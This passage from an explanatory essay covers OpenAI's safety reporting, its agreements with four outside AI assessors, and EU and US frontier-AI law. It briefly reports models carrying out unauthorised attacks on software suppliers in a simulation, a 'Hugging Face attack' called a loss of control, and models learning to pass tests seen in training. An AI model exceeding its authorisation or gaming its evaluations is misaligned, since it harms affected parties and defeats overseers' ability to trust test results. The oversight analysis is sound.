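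OpenAI has answered some criticism by revising its reports. In September, it revised the GPT-6 Astra card and clarified which alignment tests it had built after training. This matters because a model may learn to pass a test that existed during its training. OpenAI's adoption of safety cases could be a much better answer, if it publishes enough of them for outsiders to follow the argument. Anthropic has responded with its Risk Reports, which do set out arguments. METR's review of one shows that outsiders can find specific mistakes when a company does this.

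### Who checks the company's judgement

Outside evaluators can find problems that a company's own comparisons miss. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model acted more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol in agentic tasks where users asked for help with violence or fraud. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation. Both findings can be true, because refusing a criminal's request is different from staying within bounds on a legitimate task. Someone who read only about the refusals would get too favourable an impression of the model.

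Most outside evaluators have had only brief access to models. In September 2026, after Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" too. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
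| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some published |

Depending on the task, the assessors can see versions saved during training, source code, training data and monitoring systems as well as the finished model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce's work could be especially useful because almost nobody outside a company has been able to check what its tests cover. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a longer assessment in early 2027, which would include information on how test results influence release decisions.

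This is still well short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. An employee with something embarrassing to report probably won't contact Apollo on those terms.

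OpenAI also has some control over what the assessors publish. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report this and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This protection is valuable because readers can then see roughly where evidence is missing.

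Mowshowitz objects that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. METR's task is also narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. Three safety researchers consider the programme a retreat from Altman's promise. OpenAI had recently fired them, so they have a grievance, but they had also worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack and know how OpenAI deals with outside assessors.

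OpenAI replied in a statement to the American broadcaster NPR, quoted by Boise State Public Radio, that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. The programme is a real improvement on a few days of testing, but assessors still have less access than employees because they have to ask to speak to anyone who isn't on the list.

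All four assessors also work at OpenAI's invitation. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for holding the model back but argues that a private company should not be responsible for such a decision. KBC quotes a similar view from Tony Cohn of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, who wants independent, government-approved regulators to verify safety.

### What the law requires and what it leaves to the company

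The European Union comes closest to requiring the explanation that critics want. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks. A company that signs the code of practice agrees to define measurable risk tiers, justify how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and include a safety margin for errors in its tests and safeguards. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company should not proceed. It must also send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risk acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold.

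The last requirement nearly obliges the company to state what would change its mind. But the company gives the full explanation to the regulator, not the public, and chooses the tiers and the size of the margin itself. The regulator can object to a careless choice but has no official figure to compare it with.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, relies more on public disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they set capability thresholds, assess whether a model has reached them, and review safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively internally. When they release a model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe the role of any outside evaluators. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion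 in damage, in a single incident. It doesn't set how likely such an incident must be before a company has to hold a model back.

SB 53 allows the state to seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own framework. A published pass mark therefore becomes a legal obligation, which should make companies' promises more credible. But the penalties also give companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a broken promise to weigh all the evidence is much harder to prove than a broken promise not to release a model that exceeds its authority in more than 1% of runs.

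In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) list the level of detail in companies' frameworks among the main choices California faces. They describe California's law as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the claims. To make that verification effective, they want the state to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and to make sure the state gets enough information about serious incidents.

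Singer and colleagues note that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York, where the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and in Illinois, with SB 315. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Such a rule would let a court judge more than the company's own framework, although the court would still have to decide what is unreasonable.

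OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the European and Californian requirements. It reviews the framework at least once a year, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. OpenAI still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks, including internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.

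California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. Florida's attorney general has asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, Engadget reports. If the court agrees, OpenAI will need that oversight before it has a finished model to test.
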